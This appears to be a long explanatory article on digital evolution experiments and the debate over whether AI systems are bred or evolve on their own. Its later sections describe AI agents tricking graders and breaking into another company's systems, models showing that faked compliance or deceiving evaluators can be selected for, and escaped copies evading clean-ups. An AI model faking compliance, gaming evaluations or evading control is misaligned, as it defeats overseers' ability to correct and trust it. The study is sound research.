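Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop. One arose when a single-bit change turned the marker for the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The altered program measured itself as 45 instructions long and made a 45-instruction copy that lacked the copying routine. This copy could not reproduce on its own, but Tierra lets programs run, but not overwrite, one another's code, so it used its neighbours' copying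 routines. When parasites became too common, they could no longer find a host nearby, and their numbers fell until the hosts recovered.

Hosts 79 instructions long later evolved resistance to the parasites, and parasites 51 instructions long evolved ways round it. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Over several days, an automatic recorder saved more than 29,000 different self-copying programs, in over 300 sizes.

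Ray wrote no fitness function, but he could influence which programs selection favoured through the rules he set. He told the University of Delaware Messenger that he had predefined little beyond the "physics and chemistry" of the programs' universe, and he had not planned the parasites. However, he had designed the instruction set to tolerate mutation, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it. He also chose how processor time varied with a program's length. Equal turns favoured short programs, while another setting favoured long ones, which grew past 23,000 instructions in one run.

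Selection did not keep every population alive, either. Two communities died out after long runs in which the average program had grown about tenfold. Ray had kept the error rate per instruction fixed, so longer programs collected more errors each time they were copied. He suspected that the programs had "melted". In that process, the second term of Price's equation overwhelms the first, and Tierra had nothing to correct it.

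### Avida

Parasites are shorter than their hosts, so they leave open whether unguided copying ever builds anything elaborate. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, using a system called Avida. It too begins with a hand-written program that can copy itself. The program is 50 instructions long, of which 15 are needed for copying and 35 are blanks. Each population held 3,600 programs, and each new program replaced an old one.

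Avida adds rewards for performing logical operations. A program that reads in two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs the correct result of an operation gets more processor time, so it copies itself faster. Nine operations earned rewards. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions performs logic, and EQU needs at least five uses of it in the right arrangement.

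EQU, the most complex of nine rewarded operations, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which they rewarded only EQU. It evolved in none of them, even though they produced more variants, about 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million. No particular simpler operation was essential. When the experimenters removed the reward for one or two at a time, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

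The experimenters also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, and 18 of those steps had made the program worse. The step just before EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had that version, and selection nearly eliminated it. A breeder choosing the best programs at the time would have discarded it. Yet when the experimenters reversed that harmful mutation in the program that could perform EQU, the program lost the ability.

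The designers contributed more here than in Tierra, since they decided what to reward and by how much, but they did not write the solutions. The first programs to perform EQU used from 17 to 43 instructions to do it, and the populations evolved this ability in different ways.

### Copying programs from random code

Ray and Lenski's group both began with a program that could copy itself, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began without one in *Computational Life*. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. In their main language, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, such as moving a pointer, copying one byte or looping, and the rest do nothing. In each round the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps and splits it back into two. A running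 program can overwrite itself or its partner. Nothing scores the programs, and no instruction copies a whole program.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs took over the memory within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They detected takeovers by compressing the memory's contents, because a memory full of copies compresses far better than one full of random bytes. To check whether the copiers had been there from the start by luck, they stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, and only three showed a takeover. When they planted one working copier, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. With mutation switched off and the pairings fixed in advance, about half the long runs still produced a takeover. They concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

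Some of the same researchers have since corrected that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises a single self-copier, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. Interacting programs produced their first copier after about 5 million programs on average, compared with about 29 million when programs were generated completely at random. But random generation needed an average of only 450,000 programs when half the bytes were instructions, and 94,000 when the byte value 64 joined the instructions. Programs are 64 bytes long, so that value helps to line up the two pointers for copying. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier, but a copier needs it to spread, because it spreads by overwriting other programs.

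This seems to improve the account, because it separates two events that the 2024 experiment measured as one. Chance can produce the first copier. Selection explains only what happens after that, because it needs heredity, and there is none until a copier exists.

Whether copiers arise also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. Copiers planted in either version often took over, but none arose from random bytes, even after billions of executions.

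A third experiment, reported in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), combines the random start with Avida's rewards. It used over half a million random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor. The researchers divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate. A program that calculates its polynomial correctly is always chosen for pairing, while one that fails has a 30% chance of being chosen. Pairing doesn't copy a program, which still has to copy itself.

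Over a million rounds, copying and calculating both appeared. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. More compact copiers then replaced them, using a Z80 instruction that moves a whole block of memory at once, and the spare bytes filled with code for the calculations. When the researchers removed that instruction and its close relatives, a slower copier evolved that used a loop to copy step by step.

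Cicala and colleagues got a result similar to Avida's when they isolated a population and gave it one hard polynomial. The population consistently failed to solve it, even with rewards for partial progress. Populations solved hard problems only when groups with easier problems were nearby and programs occasionally moved between groups.

### Whether the programmer supplies the answer

Dembski and Marks, who trace a search program's success to its programmer, offer a way to measure the programmer's contribution. Let p be the chance that blind guessing finds the target in a given number of tries, and q the chance that the program does. The program's "active information" is log₂(q/p) bits, so each bit doubles the chance of success. A program that succeeds half the time, where guessing succeeds one time in 1,024, has nine bits of active information.

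Searches this good are rare. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves that for any fixed problem, at most one in 2ᵇ of all possible search strategies has b bits or more. For nine bits, that is at most one in 512. Anyone who has such a strategy presumably didn't pick it at random, and Dembski and Marks want to know where it came from.

Some programs select for a target that the programmer wrote into them. In 1986 Richard Dawkins published one that starts with random letters and keeps whichever altered copy comes closest to a line from *Hamlet*. Dawkins warned that having this target made the program misleading as a model of evolution, which has no distant target.

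The measure also works on the random-code experiments. By changing the mix of bytes, Knierim and colleagues cut the search for a copier from 29 million programs to 94,000, a factor of about 310, or a little over eight bits. People supplied all of those bits, knowing what a copier needs. The original interacting programs, at 5 million, were only about two and a half bits better than guessing.

In Avida, the complex feature evolved in 23 populations when simpler features were also rewarded and in none when they weren't, so the smaller rewards made the difference. Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say they had "stacked the deck", and they reply that Darwin's theory requires exactly this, because it holds that complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, adds in *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*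 (2014) that Avida doesn't simulate evolution, because its programs really do replicate, mutate and evolve. Both replies are sound as far as they go, but four researchers put the smaller rewards into Avida, so the experiment can't show whether living things had similar ones in nature.

The more general argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s and which are the source of the claim that no search beats blind guessing on average over all possible problems. But nearly all possible problems are patternless, so a search cannot use one candidate's score to predict the scores of its neighbours. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) gives the usual reply, that natural evolution almost certainly exploits the structure of the problems it meets. For example, a slightly longer wing usually has only slightly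 different lift.

This reply is easy to overstate. Wolpert points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the theorem still holds if some problems are likelier than others, because no method does better than any other when results are averaged over all the ways the likelihoods might be distributed. A method's success depends on how well it matches the problems it meets, so Dembski and Marks can reasonably say that the match needs explaining.

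They have less reason to say that a programmer must explain it. A ball dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom far more often than a randomly placed ball would, so by their definition the bowl supplies active information. A valley carved by a glacier would supply it too. Active information measures only how much better a process does than guessing, so it cannot show whether anyone designed the process.

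In the computer experiments there is no doubt that people made the bowl. They made different amounts of it:

| Experiment | What the designers supplied | What arose during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A copier, an instruction set that tolerates mutation, rules for processor time and deletion | Parasites, resistance to them, programs that exploit parasites |
| Avida | A copier, nine rewarded operations and the size of each reward | Programs that perform the operations |
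| Computational Life | Random bytes, a language with copying and loops, the pairing rule | The copier |
| Cicala and colleagues | Random bytes, the Z80's instructions, 32 tasks, a rule linking success to pairing | The copier, its more compact replacements, solutions to the tasks |

Everything in the middle column was in place before the run began. The smuggling dispute is therefore about origins, like the simpler complaint that somebody wrote the program. Even if Dembski and Marks were completely right, Tierra's parasites would still have needed only a working computer with power, and no human help, to get from one generation to the next.

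### Twelve flasks

That kind of dependence is much easier to notice in the bacteria experiment that Richard Lenski, who also worked on Avida, began in 1988 than in a computer, where the electricity arrives without anyone thinking about it. Mauger (2025) describes the routine in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*. Twelve flasks hold separate populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from the same ancestor. Every day somebody moves 1% of the liquid from each flask into a new flask with fresh glucose. By the next day, the bacteria have multiplied about a hundredfold, which is between six and seven doublings, and used up the glucose.

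Every cell has the same 1% chance of going into the next flask, so the person with the pipette doesn't choose among the bacteria. Variants that have left more descendants by morning are more likely to be in the sample. Mutants that use glucose faster have repeatedly displaced slower ones this way. Improvement has slowed, but UT Austin reported in 2022, after 75,000 generations, that it had not stopped.

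The routine still affects what counts as fit. The ancestral bacteria took about an hour to start growing in a fresh flask, while their descendants start almost at once. Nobody asked for that trait, but it helps because the bacteria get a fresh flask every day. It might not help in a pond.

People can also supply an opportunity without knowing it. The growth liquid also contains citrate, which the researchers add to help the bacteria get iron. *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate under these conditions. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, the bacteria in one flask evolved the ability, and the flask turned visibly cloudier because it held many more cells. By 2022, none of the other eleven populations had evolved it.

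Although nobody picks the winners, the experiment depends almost completely on people. Members of Lenski's laboratory came in at weekends and on holidays to keep it running. If everyone stayed at home, growth would end within a day, when the glucose ran out. Selection would probably continue for a while among the starving cells, but it would be a different kind of selection, favouring those that survived longest without food, and it would end when the last cell died.

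The experiment has survived interruptions because every 500 generations the researchers mix samples with a protective chemical and store them at −80°C. Frozen cells don't divide, so they don't evolve, but they can start again where they left off. When the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work in March 2020, the transfers stopped for about six months, according to Michigan State University. The researchers then revived frozen samples and resumed the experiment. No selection took place during the gap, and its length had no effect on the bacteria as long as the freezer kept working.

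The freezer also allowed the experiment to move between laboratories. Lenski started it at the University of California, Irvine, and took it to Michigan State in 1991. In 2022 he handed it to Jeffrey Barrick, a former member of his laboratory who was then at the University of Texas at Austin. The bacteria travelled frozen on dry ice, and Barrick revived them on 21 June. They returned to Michigan State when Barrick moved there. *Return of the coli*, a 2025 post on the experiment's website, gives the restart date as 10 September that year, at 82,000 generations. Lenski, explaining why he chose Barrick, mentioned his expertise in evolution and genomics and his team, which was large enough to keep up the daily transfers.

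## Whether AI systems are bred or evolve by themselves

In Lenski's experiment, people keep the bacteria alive without choosing among them, whereas people who work with AI systems also do most of the choosing. A company tests several versions of a model, releases one and builds the next from it, and customers keep some products and drop others. Lewontin's three conditions hold, at least loosely, because the versions vary, later ones resemble those they came from, and some are copied far more than others. But the conditions also hold for dairy herds, which few people would say evolve by themselves.

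Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry named this difference in April 2026, in a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They class Tierra as an ecosystem, though it is a sealed one. They think AI research is drifting from breeding towards ecosystems. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagreed in the same journal that July, and the three replied.

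### The argument about domestication

The dispute goes back to 2023, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". He argued that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection, and that it will give AI systems the drives typical of evolved creatures, which are to preserve themselves, to dominate and to gather resources. Boudry's popular account of the debate, "Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral" (Quillette, 2026), contrasts this with the more common worry that self-preservation comes with intelligence, because a machine has to survive to achieve almost any goal. Hendrycks's argument doesn't require an intelligent machine, because a variant that is hard to delete leaves more copies whether or not it can reason about deletion.

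Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. They call AI development a form of domestication. In their view, companies mostly want docile, obedient systems, so even ruthless competition between companies needn't produce selfish machines. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which escaped and reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

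On this view, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Human Progress points out that house cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, since most of them roam. A cat can depend on someone for every meal and still choose its own mates, so feeding a population and controlling its breeding are separate matters.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with livestock is falsely reassuring, for three reasons. Nobody controls copying centrally once a model is public. Developers select for ability, which may weaken control. And attempts to eradicate an escaped AI will favour the copies that are hardest to remove.

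### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Zhang and colleagues built in 2025 to improve coding agents. It keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only one. On each pass it picks an agent from the archive, uses a language model to produce a modified version of that agent's code, and tests the result on programming problems. Versions that still work go into the archive and can be picked and modified in later passes.

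The agents differ in their code, such as the tool they use for editing files or the checks they make before submitting an answer, but the language model behind them stays the same. Offspring inherit their parent's code, including any earlier improvements. People wrote the tests. SWE-bench is a set of bugs to fix in real software, and Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues reported that scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. Newer models beat both scores without any evolution, but this section is about the method.

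Müller's group counts the system among the techniques that are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long version of his PNAS commentary, Boudry calls it breeding, because success on tests people chose largely decides which agents have offspring. He seems to be right, since people set the fitness function and wrote the program that does the copying. The system differs from dairy breeding in that selection can also improve the source of new variants, because an agent that is better at coding may also be better at rewriting agents.

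A bred system can still run without its breeder present. The tests score the agents automatically, so the machine could run unattended for a weekend, or for months, until the money for calls to the language model ran out. Whether a process is a breeder or an ecosystem scenario depends on who set the standard and who controls the copying, not on how long it can run alone.

### Many breeders and no plan

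Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download, alter and redistribute. Users, hobbyists and competitors pick the variants that suit them. Müller's group writes that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at getting past filters.

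Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of farmers, most without a plan, produced dog breeds and the medieval varieties of crops. A criminal who selects for skill at fraud is still a breeder, but one with bad intentions. If anything, he argues, a wide range of tastes among breeders makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type.

AI models that hobbyists download and alter are bred and do not evolve by themselves, because their evolution would stop if every hobbyist lost interest. But many people breeding models can still produce something that none of them wanted, particularly if they all face the same pressure, such as the cost of computing.

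*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. The researchers created populations of 20 agents that all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with every task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

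Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token (roughly, a fragment of a word) it wrote. The experimenters replaced any agent whose balance fell below zero. For each replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite its prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had access to the payment rules, and the agents got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

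An agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even in the first market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. The initial agents averaged 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer, so most were heading for bankruptcy in either market. As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations without money. Each round, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind.

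| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No market | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. A model that writes out its working gets more of these problems right but uses more tokens, so charging for tokens selected against showing any working. Prompts from the last rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

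The populations without a market drifted towards longer and more accurate answers. The drift was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting itself may favour elaborate prompts. That effect would belong to the copying term in Price's equation, not to selection. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore don't attribute the rise in token use in the accuracy market to selection, though they do attribute the other three changes to it.

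The researchers describe their design as similar to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function, so they were breeding the systems. They chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and token use go together. A firm trimming its computing bill may not know what else it is selecting against. It would soon notice a calculator that was wrong nine times in ten, but many firms use AI for work that is harder to check.

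### Breeding for ability

Farmers have bred cows for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait helps the cow or the beet to escape. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this will make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape their control.

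Boudry points to chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far outplay any grandmaster but are as easy to switch off as ever. He argues that a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, and doesn't come with ability alone.

The example is of limited help because a chess program can act only on the board. An agent that is good at finding flaws in software can also find flaws in the software that confines it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI that involved roughly 1,200 agents. The agents spent much of their effort studying the grading system and trying to trick or alter it, and about 700 took part in breaking into the live computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. This doesn't show that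 the agents had a drive to dominate anyone, so it doesn't refute Boudry's point about motives, but people can lose control of a system that has no such drive.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that relying on outward behaviour carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders also selected for outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics.

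The arithmetic supports the trio here. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure, and a popular model may be used a million times in a morning. A dog breeder also has trouble detecting a rare vicious temperament, but a vicious dog bites one person at a time, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaw.

The reply also mentions that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without explicit instructions. Müller and colleagues say this ability could lead to the ecosystem scenario, but they don't claim that evolution produced it. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out the benefits lost by holding a technology back, though he too would ban the release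 of self-replicating agents.

They disagree more sharply about deception. Boudry thinks that language models produce deceptive text because their training data contains deceptive text written by people, and that companies select against it by retraining any model they catch deceiving. He writes that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. Whether it does depends on how people decide which models to keep. If they keep the ones that impress them, a model that impresses them by deception will leave more descendants than an equally able one that doesn't. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. However, each agent revised its own instructions, so the experiment didn't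 involve selection within a population.

### Programs that design their successors

Harris has worked out what follows when human judgement decides which AIs reproduce. His model is a breeder scenario with an unusual division of labour. Programs determine which successors they propose, and people determine which programs get computing power. The rule for one generation, summed over every possible parent program m, is:

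yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

- yₘ(t) is the amount of program m running in generation t.
- fₘ is its fitness, meaning how much computing power people give to its successors.
- Qₙₘ is the probability that program m, when it proposes a successor, proposes program n.

People can change f but not Q, which the program's code determines. Successors may also have little in common with their parents, whereas offspring in ordinary biology are slightly altered copies. The model assumes that no program recurs, so the population moves outwards along a branching tree of designs.

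Average fitness can fall even when people keep backing the fitter programs. Suppose that equal amounts of two programs are running. The first has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1. The second has fitness 2, and so do all its descendants. Average fitness starts at 2.5. In the next generation, three units of the first program's offspring run alongside two units of the second's, and the average drops to 1.4. It then climbs towards 2 as the second program's descendants take over, but never returns to 2.5. In the most extreme case Harris gives, each program can propose only one successor, and each is worse than the last. Fitness can then fall towards zero, because people have no alternatives to choose.

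A program's long-run success depends on the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. This exponent is 1 for the first program, despite its high fitness, and 2 for the second.

Harris's "locking" condition prevents this kind of loss. Every program must have at least some fixed chance of proposing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. Suppose that chance is 10%. The first program then leaves a few locked copies with fitness 3, and these triple in every generation. The average still dips to about 1.5 at first, but it reaches 2.85 by the tenth generation and continues towards 3. Harris proves that, with locking and an upper limit on the fitness of reachable programs, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value.

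A weaker condition, which Harris calls preservation, isn't enough. It requires only that each program have some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself. If the first program and its equally fit successor each have a 10% chance of producing another equally fit program, the fit line is multiplied by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 each generation and dwindles, and the average still ends up at 2.

Locking can be unsafe because it preserves whatever people reward, including successful deception. Harris supposes that a program's fitness is its real ability plus its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing able successors. If ability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, the highest reachable fitness is 13. With locking, average fitness must approach 13, which requires both parts to approach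 their maximum. A population of honest, perfectly able programs would stay at 10, and a deceptive line would outgrow it.

Something similar has happened in rice fields, where farmers who weeded by eye left behind the weeds that looked most like rice. The surviving weeds were so hard to spot because the farmers were quite good at weeding.

Harris provisionally advises basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human opinion, roughly as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. This removes the reward for deceiving human judges, but programs may still evolve ways to score well without doing the intended task. High average fitness also does not rule out disaster if a single bad program could cause one. The model leaves out much that could matter, including communication between AIs, merging of code, and programs that adjust their designs to what people do.

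### Stamping out escaped copies

The trio also argues that when AIs have already escaped, any control that is less than 100% effective selects for the ability to evade it, as the widespread use of antibiotics selects for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a self-copying program has spread across many computers, and one copy in 10,000 has a feature that makes it hard to detect. A clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of these resistant ones, and the program copies itself back to its former numbers before the next clean-up. Each round multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by 50, so resistant copies make up about 0.5% of the population after one round, 20% after two and 93% after three. The first two clean-ups may still look successful, because each deletes about 99% of all copies.

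The argument is sound, and Boudry accepts it, but it applies only to a population that copies itself between clean-ups and passes on the resistant feature. A company that deletes a model from its own disks doesn't breed resistance. Complete eradication doesn't select for anything either, although it is rare. Quillette gives the example of smallpox, still the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated.

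It is also uncertain how well a domesticated AI would do in the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, observes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that many have escaped and thrived anyway. An escaped AI would also need computers, and copying its files to a rented server does not produce another server. The essay *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed us unless they learn to replicate themselves completely, without human help.

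Boudry expects an arms race, not a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in one for decades without disaster, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But most parasites cannot outlive their hosts, so whether the comparison with parasites applies to an escaped AI depends on how much the AI still needs people.

### How much depends on dependence

Lo and Zhao model that question using families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure. Each copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or uses everything to replicate itself. In a normal generation, the selfish copies multiply faster. But with probability p, a shock such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown hits the whole family at once. People then restore each aligned copy with probability s and each selfish copy with probability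 1 − s. The family may also be able to restore itself to some extent.

Growth compounds over generations, so one near-extinction can cost a family more than it gained in many good years. Helping people therefore works as insurance. If people offer only restoration, and are right more often than not about which copies to restore, selection favours a family in which the aligned share of copies is:

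f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

Here h is the family's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. The share is zero if the result is negative, and 1 if the result is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second accounts for help that reaches selfish copies by mistake, and the third for help that the family doesn't need.

With a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% penalty for helping, the favoured share is 20% if people never make mistakes and the family cannot restore itself at all. The share falls to about 8% if people are right 90% of the time, and to zero if they are right less than about 86% of the time. Even if people never make mistakes, the share reaches zero once the family's capacity to restore itself is about a fifth of what people can offer.

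This supports Boudry's comparison, but only for dependent AI. In the model, an AI population that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive humanity to extinction, because a declining human population does less repair and the next shocks then shrink the AI population. An AI population that can restore itself well enough does not face this limit. In 1,000 simulated histories that had a fairly self-sufficient AI population and differed only in the timing of the shocks, people came out ahead in 52%.

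Lo and Zhao also examine what happens when people punish selfish copies by restricting their replication. They assume that evaluators make a mistake 10% of the time, and that a copy loses 10% of its offspring if it really complies, 15% if it fakes compliance, and 20% if it escapes human control. The table shows how fast each type multiplies, as a fraction of the rate for a selfish copy with no penalty.

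| Offspring lost if judged selfish | Openly selfish | Compliant | Fakes compliance | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Open selfishness works best under milder penalties, and faking works best under harsher ones because honest copies still suffer from the evaluators' mistakes while fakers avoid the penalty entirely.

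If the penalties end, selection starts to reverse their effects. Suppose that helping people reduces a copy's reproduction by 5% per generation, and that people no longer distinguish helpful copies from selfish ones. If 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to selfish copies falls to about 8% of its starting value in that time. Domestication would then depend on people continuing to select for helpful copies.

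The formulas are exact, but nobody knows what values to put into them. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also assume, rather than derive, that selfish AI activity reduces human population growth.

### Telling breeding from an ecosystem in practice

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, joined the PNAS exchange a week after the trio's reply. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but think that regulators cannot apply it without something to measure. They propose checking five properties of a system, including the software around the model:

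- whether it can replicate or start new copies of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it has ways of producing variants, such as rewriting its code or merging models;
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as test scores, market success or evasion of controls;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

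A test for inheritance, variation and selection would detect an evolutionary loop, but it wouldn't show whether AI systems are bred or evolve by themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine has all three and creates new agents automatically, yet its makers could end the process by stopping one program. To test for an ecosystem that evolves by itself, researchers should also check whether the copying would continue if the operator tried to stop it or stopped paying for it.

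Rana and Singh suggest release conditions that come closer to this. An agent should not be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developers should be able to revoke any variant and should test in advance that it shuts down. They also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models, so that an investigator could trace a dangerous variant to its relatives. Several of these conditions are prohibitions rather than measurements, which may make them easier to enforce, since checking whether an agent can rent a server is much easier than measuring how evolvable it is.

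## How long AI models and agents run unattended

A language model runs only when a program calls it. When an agent appears to have worked on a problem all night, a program has called a model hundreds or thousands of times. How long an agent can run without people therefore depends on that program as well as on the model.

### What makes an agent continue

The loop usually ends when the model's reply requests no further action, because the scaffolding then treats the job as finished. A model can end the loop too early, for instance by summarising its progress instead of taking the next step. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its model, has advice for cases where "a turn ends before the work is done".

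One remedy is to restart the agent. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Nobody actively intervened while they worked. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system. That averages more than 100 sessions per agent, so the project lasted far longer than a typical session.

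A new session starts with no record of earlier ones, so a long project also needs saved memory. This can be as simple as a text file where the agent writes what it has done and what it plans to do next. When the product is a set of files, as with a compiler, the unfinished files serve as part of this memory, because the next session can read them.

Some agents also have a timer, which their makers call a heartbeat. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes the heartbeat in OpenClaw, a popular framework for running agents. At intervals of four hours or more, the timer starts the agent, which looks at a website, decides whether to write anything and then stops until the next heartbeat. The timer doesn't need a person, so if the agent's owner died, it would keep starting the agent until the power or the money ran out.

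### What still improves after training

In ordinary use, an agent's weights and the user's instruction stay fixed while the agent works. The agent can still improve its work, for example by editing a program until it passes its tests, but that optimisation ends when the task does.

An agent can use saved notes to do better on later tasks without any change to its model. For example, an agent that records which supplier delivers late can order earlier next month. If somebody deletes the notes, the agent loses that improvement, and if it writes down something false, later sessions will start from the mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by rewriting the code around its model, but it doesn't change the model either.

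Changing a model's weights takes further training. A company can train a model on records of what its agents did, and could in principle automate the whole cycle, but the process would then need chips and electricity for training as well as for running the agents. An agent left alone for ten years with only its notes would still be using the model it started with, if somebody still offered it.

### Task length and running time

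The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the "time horizon", and people often mistake it for a running time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages their successful times to get the task's length. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

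p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

The fitted number a is higher for more able agents, and b is higher for agents whose success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half, which occurs when log t equals a/b. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

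METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can run. An agent that can do a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would. An agent could also spend a week on 1,000 one-hour maths problems and still have a horizon of no more than one hour, because METR counts that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

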